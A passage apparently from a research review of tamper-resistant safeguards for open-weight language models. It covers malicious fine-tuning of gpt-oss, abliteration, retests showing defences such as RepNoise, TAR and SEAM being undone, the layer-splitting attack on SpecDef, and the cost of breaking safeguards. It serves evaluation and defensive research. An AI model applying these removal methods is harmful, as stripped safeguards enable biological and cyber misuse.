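chance of success within k attempts  =  1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)
```

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and α accounts for later attempts often failing for the same reason as earlier ones. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That might be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws, but it would be risky for an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

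Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available, but would not significantly advance the frontier. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. The study, later published at ICLR 2026, was not meant to settle the overall level of risk by itself.

The researchers did not give the other open-weight models the same malicious fine-tuning, so the comparison probably errs on the side of caution by overstating how much gpt-oss added. It also does not show how dangerous those models could become with similar training.

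### How the gap changes with model size

Few organisations can spend as much on a test as OpenAI did. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, offer a cheaper method, with public software that removes a model's safeguards and tests it before and after. They define the safety gap as the resulting increase in "effective dangerous capabilities", which they estimate as:

```
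effective dangerous capability  =  accuracy on WMDP × compliance rate

safety gap  =  capability after removal − capability before removal
```

The compliance rate is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model agrees to answer. For biology, the researchers used 283 such requests. They measured the model's knowledge separately because they knew of no benchmark that pairs realistic dangerous requests with expert answers.

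The tests covered Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. One attack fine-tuned the models on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, and another was abliteration. The original models mostly complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the models with their safeguards removed complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, but accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest.

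A simplified calculation shows how this widens the gap. Suppose that removing the safeguards raises compliance from 5% to 95% at every model size. The gap would be 0.55 × 0.90, or about 0.50, for the smallest model and 0.85 × 0.90, or about 0.77, for the largest. The largest model's gap would be bigger because it has more knowledge, even though the safeguards are equally weak in both. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same trend in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. A developer who tested only the original Llama models would have missed the trend, because most of them scored below 0.05 regardless of size.

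The gap between test results before and after safeguards are removed shows how much an ordinary safety test underestimates the danger, but the capability after removal matters more for a release decision. Before any attack, Llama-3.3-70B complied with dangerous requests much more often than related models. That makes its gap smaller but doesn't make the model any safer once its safeguards are removed.

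The score is also only a rough proxy. A model that guessed on every WMDP question but complied with 95% of requests would still score about 0.24. The score may overstate the danger because it assumes that a model can answer dangerous questions as well as it answers the harmless ones in WMDP. It may also understate the danger because the toolkit mainly removes refusals and doesn't try to teach the model new skills, whereas OpenAI did. The toolkit's results are therefore more useful as a quick check than as an estimate of what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

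### Which developers publish such tests

When Casper and colleagues published their review in March 2026, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They examined the documentation for ten widely downloaded language models, each from a different organisation. Six of the ten developers mentioned choosing training data for safety, none mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI reported tests of a tampered model. Developers may have run tests they did not report.

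Meta released a much larger open-weight model in October. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open-Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model received additional safety training because its weights would be public, and that it met the release thresholds in Meta's risk framework. The announcement refers readers to a model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report, but does not itself mention tests with the safeguards removed.

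Outsiders may find it hard to fill such gaps. The Safety Gap Toolkit, as released in 2025, could remove safeguards from models of up to about 300 billion weights on a machine with eight H100 chips, and Muse Spark Open has 816 billion. Adding support for compressed models would raise that limit.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 more gradually. According to Tse and colleagues, selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings before the company widened access, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staged release gives a developer time to act on bad results while it can still withhold the weights. It is most useful if the testers can also modify the model.

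The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* recommends testing resistance to abliteration before open release. That test would measure how hard the safeguards are to remove, whereas OpenAI's method measures what an attacker gains by removing them. A developer needs to measure that gain even if the model resists abliteration, because such resistance is weak evidence that the model will also resist fine-tuning.

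### How much depends on the tester's effort

A worst-case test finds only the worst case its testers manage to produce, so they will underestimate what the model can do if they use poor training data or stop too early. Developers also have a reason not to try very hard, since a bad result could delay or prevent a release. The retests of RepNoise and TAR found a similar problem with defences, several of which looked strong until someone changed the attack.

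Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fallen short because their training sets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not try training gpt-oss on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. Casper and colleagues add that small amounts of fine-tuning or extra reasoning can sometimes improve a model well beyond its advertised ability. Attackers can also combine models or apply techniques invented after the release.

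Still, there are reasons to take OpenAI's estimate seriously. OpenAI used its own reinforcement-learning system, which few attackers could match. In cybersecurity, it also tried imitating successful solutions and choosing the best of several actions, but neither raised the score by more than four percentage points. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, which suggests the result did not depend mainly on finding an ideal training method.

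This makes a large oversight less likely, though the estimate is still not an upper limit. Outside auditors with full access to the weights could reduce the conflict of interest, and a safety margin can allow for what everyone missed. Tse and colleagues recommend lower capability limits for open-weight models than for closed ones, and reporting the remaining risk with wider uncertainty.

Choosing such a margin should be easier than estimating how long a safeguard will last, because testers can see whether more effort is still making the model more capable. A single new attack can invalidate a durability estimate, as happened with TAR.

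### When each release raises the baseline

OpenAI's conclusion relied partly on marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond that of existing tools. If an attacker can download an equally capable model elsewhere, withholding this one prevents little harm and keeps it from researchers and other honest users.

Every release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so increases in risk can add up even when each one is judged acceptable. Suppose developers accept a three-point improvement on a test of dangerous capability. After ten such releases, the best available model would score 30 points higher. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

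The gpt-oss results can be read as reassuring or worrying. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites them as evidence that open-weight models had almost caught up with closed ones. The small differences that made gpt-oss look like a minor addition also suggest that open-weight models as a group were moving towards a level where the danger might no longer be minor.

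An absolute limit addresses this problem in principle. OpenAI's comparison with o3 partly served as such a limit because o3 was below the High level. Tse and colleagues propose unrestricted release only when the risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and maliciously modified versions. They recommend staged or restricted access for riskier models and suspending the release of any model that crosses a red line. They also advise developers to periodically review the cumulative trend, because a limit that moves with the frontier would have the same flaw as a purely marginal comparison.

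The 2025 tests provide little evidence of how close current models are to such a limit. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo, the open-weight model it released in December, outperforms the closed GPT-5.5 on tasks drawn from Amazon's own businesses. Good performance on those tasks doesn't establish dangerous biological or cyber capability, but Ergo needs its own worst-case test because the gpt-oss result can't substitute for one.

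Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace. They wrote that safe releases would then probably require new approaches, such as methods like TAR for preventing harmful fine-tuning and better protection for society against biological and cyber threats. Worst-case testing lets a developer release a model without durable safeguards as long as the model stays below the limit once its safeguards are removed. If the model exceeds the limit, the developer would need a safeguard that survives tampering, or would have to keep the weights closed until society could withstand the misuse.

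## Why the defences failed and where the cases differ

The table compares six defences that other researchers have attacked, including data filtering, which lasted longest.

| Defence | What it tries to do | Durability its developers claimed | Durability in retests | Cost to general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | Turn activations on harmful text into noise | Harmfulness of 0.13 or less after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples | Worst of five shuffled runs about as harmful as the undefended model; 100 harmless examples also largely undid it | MMLU down 1 point; less help with harmless questions that sound dangerous |
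| TAR, biology version | Make simulated fine-tuning attacks fail | Thousands of steps in 2024, hundreds in the 2025 version | A 1,000-step attack with a longer warm-up largely succeeded every time | MMLU down 11 points; school mathematics down from 74% to 5% |
| RMU | Push activations on hazardous text in a random direction | None against fine-tuning | Ten examples from the retain set raised the WMDP biology score from 30% to 62% | MMLU down 1 to 2 points; larger losses in subjects such as virology |
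| SEAM | Make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model | Harmful fine-tuning inevitably damages the model | 73% of harmful requests succeeded after fine-tuning, compared with 77% without a defence | MMLU down 5 points |
| Booster | Reduce what a step of harmful fine-tuning achieves | Aimed at weaker attacks | Average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended model's | MMLU-Pro down 8 to 14 points on one Llama model |
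| Data filtering | Keep hazardous knowledge out of training | Up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens | Mixed; one attack raised the WMDP biology score above 60% in about 126 steps | Little or none |

Qi and colleagues retested RepNoise and TAR, Łucki and colleagues retested RMU, Kuo and colleagues retested SEAM, Hossain and colleagues retested Booster, and Rosati and colleagues attacked a filtered model. These tests used different models and attacks, so the rows don't form a ranking.

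Casper and colleagues describe a similar gap across the field. Developers often report that a defence withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best defence in outsiders' tests lasted several hundred steps. The different units make this gap look larger than it is, since 300 steps with batches of 32 use 9,600 examples. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison but give both figures in steps, which exaggerates the gap.

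### Knowledge that was still in the model

Most of these defences made a model less likely to use its knowledge but left the knowledge in place. The evidence is strongest for unlearning methods such as RMU, because Deeb and Roger recovered some facts by retraining models on others. For RepNoise, the evidence is mainly the recovery after training on 100 harmless examples. For TAR, it is somewhat weaker, because the biology text that restored the model's score may have contained a few of the answers.

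SEAM and the refusal version of TAR train a model to refuse, so abliteration is a good test of how much knowledge they leave in the model. Abliteration can't teach the model anything new. Kuo and colleagues found that a SEAM model scored 61.5% on MMLU after abliteration, down from 63.0%. The attacker therefore gets a model that complies and still has nearly all of its general knowledge.

Kuo and colleagues conclude that a robust defence will have to eliminate harmful knowledge. Casper and colleagues suggest that training a finished model may never thoroughly remove some kinds of knowledge. Removal is also an incomplete defence, because an attacker with suitable text can train the knowledge back into the model. Knowledge left hidden in the model explains why attackers needed so little new information, but not why recovery took so few steps, since knowledge could in principle be hidden in a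 way that takes a long time to undo.

### Resistance that depended on the training settings

TAR's resistance came at least partly from unstable training during attacks. In some attacks, gradients exploded in the first few steps, and starting more gently avoided the problem. Qi and colleagues offer this explanation only for TAR, and later measurements suggest a different cause in other models.

Rosati and colleagues ran ten earlier defences through the same kind of fine-tuning attack at several learning rates. They counted the steps until the model scored above 60% on the WMDP biology questions, and gave up after 510. These are averages over three seeds for some of the models, with the final score in brackets where the attack fell short:

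| Defence | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Learning rate 10⁻⁵ | Learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | Over 510 (55.8%) | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | Over 510 (46.8%) | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | Over 510 (30.7%) | 66 | 66 |
| Data filtering (different base model) | No result | Over 510 (47.6%) | 126 |

Exploding gradients probably don't explain the results at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where each step changes the weights very little. Rosati and colleagues think that existing defences leave the loss nearly flat in the directions the attacker needs, so small steps achieve almost nothing. In the runs where RepNoise, NPO and gradient difference resisted the attack, the gradients became very small and the loss stopped falling.

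Both explanations may apply to TAR, with flatness protecting it at low learning rates and instability at higher ones. Flatness alone fits TAR poorly. When the researchers used AdaHessian, a training rule that adjusts each step to the curvature of the loss, RMU models passed 60% at all three learning rates tested, but every TAR run broke down. The distinction hardly matters to an attacker, because a short search over learning rates finds one that works.

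The last row of the table shows a 126-step attack on the filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues had run their own attacks for about 10,000 steps at a slightly lower learning rate. But they had stopped training their unfiltered model when it reached 50% on the standard version of this test, so an attack that takes the filtered model past 60% must have taught it facts or test-taking skills that the unfiltered model lacked. Test-taking skills probably account for some of the gain, because undefended Llama rose from 48% to 61% in ten steps. The attack therefore shows that a filtered model's score is easy to raise, but it is weak evidence about how much hazardous knowledge the model gained.

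### Training against too few attacks

Casper and colleagues point out that each method that simulates tampering during training covers only a narrow class of attacks. TAR is the clearest example. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues simulated only full-parameter fine-tuning, and LoRA then restored most of the model's score.

ART, which Kuo and colleagues built by simulating abliteration, is instead weak against fine-tuning. Used alone on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it reduced abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65% but left fine-tuning's at about 77%, the same as with no defence. Adding ART to TAR lowered both rates compared with TAR alone.

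This somewhat supports Casper and colleagues' suggestion that training against more varied attacks might protect a model more generally. The evidence is thin because it comes from one combination of two methods, tested by ART's own developers. TAR also resisted some attacks not included in its training, so the range of simulated attacks can't be the only thing that matters.

This cause doesn't apply to RMU or RepNoise, which don't simulate an attacker. But RepNoise had a related weakness, because it depended on the attacker using data similar to the defender's.

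### Averages and single runs

Reporting an average can hide an attack that works, as happened with LoRA in TAR's preprint, although it doesn't weaken the defence itself. The headline result for data filtering was also an average. RepNoise was tested in single runs, which hid how much its results varied.

Critics of these defences also report averages. In the tests by Rosati and colleagues, gradient difference lasted an average of 223 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, with a standard deviation of 248 across three seeds. Two runs of about 80 steps and one that reached the 510-step limit would produce those figures, and an attacker would keep the model from one of the short runs.

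### The precedent in image recognition

Defences in image recognition went through a similar series of failures. An attacker makes small changes to an image, usually by following the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels, until the classifier mislabels it. Some defences masked this gradient, for example by adding randomness or a processing step with no useful derivative. Images that could fool the classifier still existed, but the standard attacks couldn't find them.

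In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that seven of nine defences accepted at one leading conference relied on this effect. They broke six of them completely and one partially, with methods such as replacing a non-differentiable step with a smooth approximation and averaging over the randomness. In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 more defences, even though the developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. Qi and colleagues, who include Carlini, hope research on open-weight safeguards can avoid repeating this pattern.

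The parallel is close in testing. RepNoise and TAR both stopped a standard attack but failed after a small change to it. TAR's exploding gradients also resemble one kind of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues described.

It is less clear that the other defences work by masking gradients. If they made the gradients noisy, averaging over more examples should defeat them. Rosati and colleagues tried combining ten batches in each step and raising the batch size to 64, but neither weakened most of the defences much. They say this doesn't fully rule out noisy gradients.

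The filtered model was an exception. Its score passed 60% after about 200 steps when each step used ten batches of 16 examples, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, where the usual attack had failed. The researchers suggest that filtering may have obscured the gradients. A simpler possibility is that 160 examples per step gave the model more text to learn from, which matters more for a model that lacks the knowledge.

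The attackers also face different limits. Tests in image recognition usually cap how much an attacker may change the picture, so a defender can try to withstand every change within that cap. Someone who has downloaded a model can change its weights as much as they like, limited only by cost, which makes the defender's task harder.

The precedent is partly encouraging, because adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images, held up well when Athalye and colleagues tested it. TAR applies the same idea to weights. But simulating a long fine-tuning run takes much more computation than altering an image, so TAR's training can cover only a small part of what an attacker might do.

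### The theory of slowing an attacker down

Training converges when further steps no longer reduce the loss much. In *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation* (2025), Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues proposed a way to "lock" a model by making convergence too slow and unstable for anyone to fine-tune it for any task. Rosati and colleagues developed this idea further in 2026 and proved mathematically how an attacker can undo the lock.

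Their theory starts from the smoothness constant L. A loss has smoothness constant L if, when the weights move a certain distance, its gradient changes by at most L times that distance. A larger L means a more sharply curved loss, which forces the attacker to use a lower learning rate. For a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, the best method that uses only gradients comes with this guarantee:

```
k  ≥  √( 2L · ‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε )  −  1
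```

Here k is the number of steps that guarantees a loss within ε of its minimum, θ₀ is the released weights and θ* is the weights at the minimum. Making L 100 times larger multiplies k by about ten. Language models' losses aren't convex, but a similar formula for non-convex losses also depends on L.

A defender could try to increase the distance between θ₀ and θ*, trap the attacker in a region where the loss is high but gradients are no help, or increase L. Rosati and colleagues reject the first option because a pretrained model is already close to good weights for many tasks. They reject traps because they are rare, hard to find and possible to escape. That leaves L, which is at least as large as σ₁(H), the largest singular value of the matrix of second derivatives H. A matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch a vector. Their first main theorem connects this value to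 the model's weights:

```
σ₁(H)  ≥  σ_r(A) · σ₁(W) · σ_s(B) · cos φ₁ · cos φ₂
```

W is one of the model's weight matrices. The theorem assumes that some block of H is a product A·W·B, and the two cosines measure how well the three matrices line up. If they line up reasonably well, a defender can make the loss more sharply curved by increasing the largest singular value of W.

The defender also has to keep the model working. The paper therefore defines a *lower-max spectral reparameterization* as a change to the model that satisfies two conditions:

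```
σ₁(H after the change)  ≥  c
distance between the model's old and new outputs  ≤  δ
```

Here c is the curvature the defender wants, and δ is zero or very small. The paper's method, SpecDef, meets both conditions by enlarging some of a matrix's singular values and adding a layer that cancels the effect.

A model with a single weight w shows why this works. Suppose its loss is ½(wx − y)², with w = x = 1. The second derivative with respect to w is x² = 1. If we replace w with the product of two weights, a = 1,000 and b = 1/1,000, the output is the same, but the second derivative with respect to b is (ax)² = 1,000,000. The attacker then has to lower the learning rate by a factor of about a million.

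When the attacker used AdamW to retrain a model on hazardous biology, SpecDef with a multiplier of 10,000 made training break down within about 13 steps on average at every learning rate tested. When the attacker fine-tuned on harmful answers instead, the same multiplier made only some runs break down at most learning rates, but a multiplier of a million made all of them break down. Even with a multiplier of a billion, the model's scores on general tests changed by no more than one point. But SpecDef also blocks legitimate fine-tuning, and it does nothing to stop attacks that need no training, such as abliteration.

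SpecDef is also easy to remove if the attacker recognises it. In the example, multiplying a by b gives back the original weight, and Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could merge the extra layers in the same way. The 2025 workshop paper compares such locks to digital rights management and the laws against circumventing it, a comparison that suits a lock that deters casual users but not experts.

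The main result covers cleverer versions of the lock as well. Under the theorem's assumptions, a defender can increase the curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices. An attacker can then split each enlarged matrix into k layers. If the largest singular value in the model is M and the model has n layers, adding at most (k − 1) · n layers reduces the largest singular value to

```
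M^(1/k)
```

For example, three layers with singular values of 100 can replace one with a singular value of 1,000,000. The attacker's model grows in proportion to k, while the defender has to multiply M by a large factor to force each increase in k.

Rosati and colleagues tested this attack on a small model, SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, after applying SpecDef to all its layers. With the strongest lock they tried, the attacker's model grew from 876 million parameters to 4.99 billion, and the time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. They also tested the attack on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but with only one layer locked.

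The proof assumes a feed-forward network, inputs of limited size and activation functions that don't greatly magnify their inputs or have large derivatives. The researchers argue that modern language models approximately meet these conditions. The attacker must also know about the lock and have the resources to run a larger model.

The paper's main text applies the result to any open-weight safety method that maximises an attacker's training time, but the proof covers only methods that increase curvature while leaving the model's outputs almost unchanged. The paper cites earlier research to reject the other two ways of slowing an attacker, but doesn't prove that they can't work.

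An appendix reports that the measured singular values of models with existing defences were close to the undefended model's, so those defences don't work by increasing curvature this way. According to the appendix, the framework "does not rule out these resistance methods as a class". The theorem is therefore a limit on one family of defences. It doesn't prove that tamper resistance is impossible, and it doesn't apply to data filtering.

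The appendix describes a different attack on existing defences that uses a very weak form of SpecDef to make flat regions of the loss steeper. Without this steepening, none of the defended models had reached 60% on the WMDP biology questions after 510 steps, while an undefended Llama got there in 100. With it, the model defended with RMU reached 60% in 23 steps, the RepNoise model in 26 and the undefended model in 20, though the gradient difference model still took 196. TAR averaged only 51%, with at least one run breaking down, so it again fits the pattern less well than the others.

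### What a sound durability test requires

Nobody can test every attack with every setting, but the retests suggest some minimum requirements. People other than the defence's developers should be able to repeat the tests on the released weights.

1. State which kinds of tampering the defence should withstand, what data the attacker has and how much they can spend. Report computing cost as well as steps, because the length of a step depends on the batch size and the model.
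2. Search over learning rates, warm-ups, training rules and both full-parameter and LoRA fine-tuning. Repeat the strongest attacks with several seeds and report the attacker's best result alongside any average.
3. Study how the defence works and design an attack against it, as Qi and colleagues did with TAR.
4. Include attacks that need no training, and try several prompt formats. Casper and colleagues add that researchers had not yet tested these defences against adversarial use of model merging, distillation or quantization (storing the weights with less precision).
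5. Fine-tune on harmless and related text to check for hidden knowledge. Run the same attacks on the undefended model and, if possible, on one that never learned the material, to separate recovery from new learning.
6. Test general ability with tasks that require writing as well as multiple-choice questions. Compare the attacked model with the original undefended one, because a defence that has already ruined the model can otherwise look durable.

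## The argument that failed defences make weight security the better investment

If safeguards against tampering keep failing, developers could concentrate on keeping the weights away from attackers instead. The argument for doing so has five steps:

1. An attacker needs a model's weights to tamper with it.
2. A developer who keeps a model closed and guards its weights well can deny them to attackers.
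3. Tamper-resistant safeguards have repeatedly failed when outsiders retested them.
4. More work on such safeguards will therefore achieve little.
5. The same money and researchers would reduce risk more in weight security.

This argument assumes that developers can guard weights well and are willing to keep their models closed. Even if both are true, the past failures of tamper-resistant safeguards don't prove that future ones will fail or that investment in weight security would achieve more.

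The claim that tampering requires the weights also needs correcting, because attackers can misuse a company's fine-tuning service, as Qi and colleagues showed with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports that combining fine-tuning with jailbreaking easily removed the guardrails of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, all closed models at the time. Stanford HAI (2024) had already warned that no known measure could guarantee against harmful customisation of either open models or closed ones with fine-tuning services. But a company can supervise or withdraw such a service, so the argument still holds if "closed" means that customers can't retrain the model freely.

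### Who holds this view

Nobody appears to have published this exact argument, but several authors defend parts of it. In 2023, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* described removing the safety training from a large Meta model with one graphics processor and less than $200. The researchers concluded that such training doesn't effectively prevent misuse once the weights are public, and urged Meta to reconsider releasing its powerful models. They tested ordinary refusal training, and their advice concerned release policy, not research funding. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes different levels of access to AI models, also describes safety fine-tuning as shallow and cheap to reverse when an attacker has the weights.

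*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an online essay about biological risks, makes the most detailed case that tamper-resistance research has low returns. It calls the outlook for open-weight safeguards "quite grim" and suggests that a change of strategy may be necessary, but doesn't propose weight security as the replacement.

Brundage argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that model weights in particular are a good target for protection, although preventing theft is hard. He is arguing against people who think companies can't stop sophisticated state attackers, or that trying would slow AI research too much. His case therefore doesn't depend on whether tamper-resistant training works.

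OpenAI took a similar position in practice in October 2023. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes a company statement saying that OpenAI shared the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models only with Microsoft and gave others access through an API. OpenAI did not apply this policy to every model, since it released the weights of gpt-oss less than two years later.

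Others cite the same weaknesses but call for more research. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel acknowledge that critics have found tamper-resistant methods easy to get around or harmful to useful capabilities, but think it "far too early" to dismiss the methods. They want companies that release open-weight models to invest more in safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes a similar recommendation, though it describes the methods as early-stage and technically demanding.

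*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors, lists tamper-resistant unlearning among its priorities for biological and chemical security. It also warns that prevention alone is not enough once weights are public, and recommends measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Someone who gives up on tamper resistance could therefore turn to these measures instead of weight security, which does nothing about models that people have already downloaded.

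### What it costs to undo a safeguard

The best evidence for low returns comes from Casper and colleagues, who found that no defence had lasted more than several hundred training steps in outsiders' tests. They add that even thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are therefore unsure whether developers can build in enough resistance to create a meaningful barrier.

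The essay puts the cost of the 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* at about $200, while Maiwald and colleagues estimated $50 for a single full-parameter run. The attack took 17 hours on two chips, so these estimates imply prices of about $6 and $1.50 per chip-hour, respectively. Someone planning a serious attack could easily afford either total.

The cost will also fall. The essay uses estimates from Epoch AI, a research group, that hardware performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three. Together, these reduce costs by a factor of 4.2 a year. If costs fall by a factor of *r* each year, a safeguard that should stay too expensive for an attacker with budget *B* for *t* years must meet this condition:

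```
cost to break today  ≥  B · r^t
```

For a budget of $10,000 and three years of protection, that gives

```
hardware progress only:          $10,000 × 1.4³  ≈   $27,000
hardware and better algorithms:  $10,000 × 4.2³  ≈  $741,000
```

These amounts are about 140 and 3,700 times the $200 estimate. The higher one is less certain. The essay's author warns that algorithmic progress may not continue smoothly, and the estimate of that progress covers training models from scratch, so fine-tuning attacks may not get cheaper as fast.

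The cost of training a similar model from scratch also limits how much a safeguard can be worth, because nobody will pay more than that to break one. The essay's example is Evo2, a 40-billion-parameter model of DNA sequences that cost about $10 million to train. At the faster rate, the cost of training a model like it would fall below $100,000 within four years. With hardware progress alone, this would take more than a decade.

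Safeguards on larger models may cost more to remove. To explore this, the essay assumes that

```
C = C₀ · (N / N₀)^k
```

where C is the cost of breaking a safeguard on a model with N parameters, C₀ is the known cost for a model with N₀ parameters, and k measures how fast the cost rises with size. A training step costs roughly in proportion to the model's size, so k is 1 if the attack takes the same number of steps on every model. Starting from $200 for 7 billion parameters, these are the values of k needed for three years of protection against a $10,000 budget:

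| Model size | Hardware progress only | Hardware and better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 700 billion parameters | 1.1 | 1.8 |

The essay's author knew of no published measurements of this relationship, but two filtering studies from 2026 now allow a rough estimate. In Maiwald and colleagues' tests of protein models, the highest cost of recovery rose about fivefold between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, which gives a k of about 1.1. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments with document filtering, the number of tokens needed fell slightly as models grew, which gives a k of about 0.9 if cost is proportional to tokens times parameters.

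Those models were far smaller than 70 billion parameters, so the estimates may not hold at that size. If k is 1, breaking the safeguard on a 700-billion-parameter model would cost about $20,000 today. In three years it would cost about $7,300 at the slower rate of decline and $270 at the faster one. Filtering could therefore delay some attackers with small budgets, but not for long.

These are only computing costs. An attacker also needs suitable data, and Casper and colleagues leave open how much of an obstacle that is. Expertise is another barrier, though the essay's author expects AI agents to lower it by helping with the engineering. The author also points out that someone who can afford to produce a biological weapon may not be deterred by another $10,000.

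### Why past results may not predict future ones

The case for low returns is strongest for safeguards added after pretraining and tested against determined attackers. Casper (2025) said in a November 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, that it was hard to overstate how limited progress on these had been. He said they resisted attack for a few dozen steps, or a couple of hundred at best. But he credited data filtering, which he had worked on himself, with a roughly tenfold improvement, and was excited about "resuscitating this field".

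How poor the record looks therefore depends on whether filtering counts as part of the field. Filtering has done less well in some outsiders' tests, but it is still a reason to fund some kinds of tamper-resistance research more than others. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an introduction for people in policy, describes open-weight safeguards as severely understudied and recommends more funding for work at the pretraining stage.

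Most of these defences date from 2024 or later, and researchers have not tried all the obvious options. Casper and colleagues suggest running tamper-resistance training for much longer, or during pretraining. They also suggest studying models that never learned a subject, to find better objectives for training other models to be equally ignorant of it. Nobody knows whether these ideas will work, but the failure of short post-training methods is only weak evidence against them.

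Some existing methods help against weaker attackers, as the tuned version of Booster did on Qwen3-8B. This would be a success to a funder who wants to reduce accidental damage, but would matter little to one worried about weapons.

The evidence also comes mostly from language models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and from safeguards against misuse by people. It provides little information about training meant to prevent a model from pursuing harmful aims of its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies the real-world effectiveness of safeguards against misuse of open-weight models as a key evidence gap. The defences could do better or worse on larger models.

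Past returns on safeguards may be low partly because incentives have been weak. Casper and colleagues write that private companies currently have limited reasons to develop robust safeguards for leading open-weight models, and that the work is risky for researchers because any success will be partial. They still consider it worthwhile because several imperfect measures can together reduce risk. Tamirisa and colleagues point to ordinary negligence law as a possible incentive, since it requires developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm and might make them liable if criminals can easily adapt their models.

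### Average and marginal returns

A field's past results show its average return, which is total benefit divided by total effort. Someone deciding where to put the next researcher needs to know the marginal return, which is how much benefit that researcher would add.

In a hypothetical example, 100 people working on weight security have reduced risk by an average of five units each, and 20 people working on tamper resistance have reduced it by an average of one unit each. The best security projects already have enough staff, so another security researcher would add one unit. Another tamper-resistance researcher would probably achieve nothing, but has a small chance of finding a method worth 30 units.

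| | Average return so far | Expected return from the next researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security | 5 | 1 |
| Tamper resistance, with a 10% chance of success | 1 | 0.10 × 30 = 3 |
| Tamper resistance, with a 2% chance of success | 1 | 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 |

The two choices are equal when the chance is one in 30. At 10%, tamper resistance is the better choice despite its poor record, and at 2% security is better, although neither field's average has changed. A different assumption about security could also reverse the answer, because the next security engineer might be worth far more than one unit at a company that had left an obvious gap in its defences.

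Repeated failures should lower our estimate of the chance of success, but by how much? Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate a probability from past attempts when we know nothing else about it. After *n* attempts that all failed, it gives

```
chance that the next attempt succeeds  =  1 / (n + 2)
```

Ten failures give a chance of about 8%, and 50 give about 2%. The estimate reaches one in 30 after 28 failures. Researchers have published dozens of tamper-resistance methods, but that doesn't settle the matter in favour of security. Many of these methods are variations on a few ideas, so they don't provide dozens of independent failures, and filtering was at least a partial success.

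The retests are therefore a good reason not to fund another small variation on a failed method, but a much weaker reason to reject a different approach.

### The possible benefit for closed models

Research on tamper resistance might also help developers who never release their weights. Casper (2025) argues in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* that this research should be a priority for both open and closed models. He starts from the finding that fine-tuning seems to be at least as good as any other method at bringing out a harmful ability, even one hidden behind an unknown trigger. In his work with Che and colleagues, fine-tuning matched or beat the prompt attacks on nearly every model.

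If a small amount of fine-tuning can't bring out a dangerous ability, an undiscovered jailbreak probably can't either. A developer could use that result in a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough to deploy. For an open-weight model, Casper thinks the same result could support the weaker claim that the model is probably no worse than the alternatives already available.

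The inference can fail if a model resists fine-tuning for the wrong reason. The first TAR model resisted most of its developers' fine-tuning attacks but output more restricted information when people used its normal chat format.

Requiring tamper resistance could also be too demanding for a closed model. Representation Rerouting failed under tampering but held up well against the prompt attacks that Che and colleagues tried, so a developer that can keep its weights secure may reasonably accept a model trained with it. Fine-tuning is still a useful test for that developer, even if nobody learns to build a model that passes it.

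Casper's argument still weakens the case for moving all effort to weight security. Weight security can't stop a customer from jailbreaking a closed model. If better tamper resistance also makes jailbreaks harder, counting only its benefits for open-weight models undervalues it.

### How experts rank the two fields

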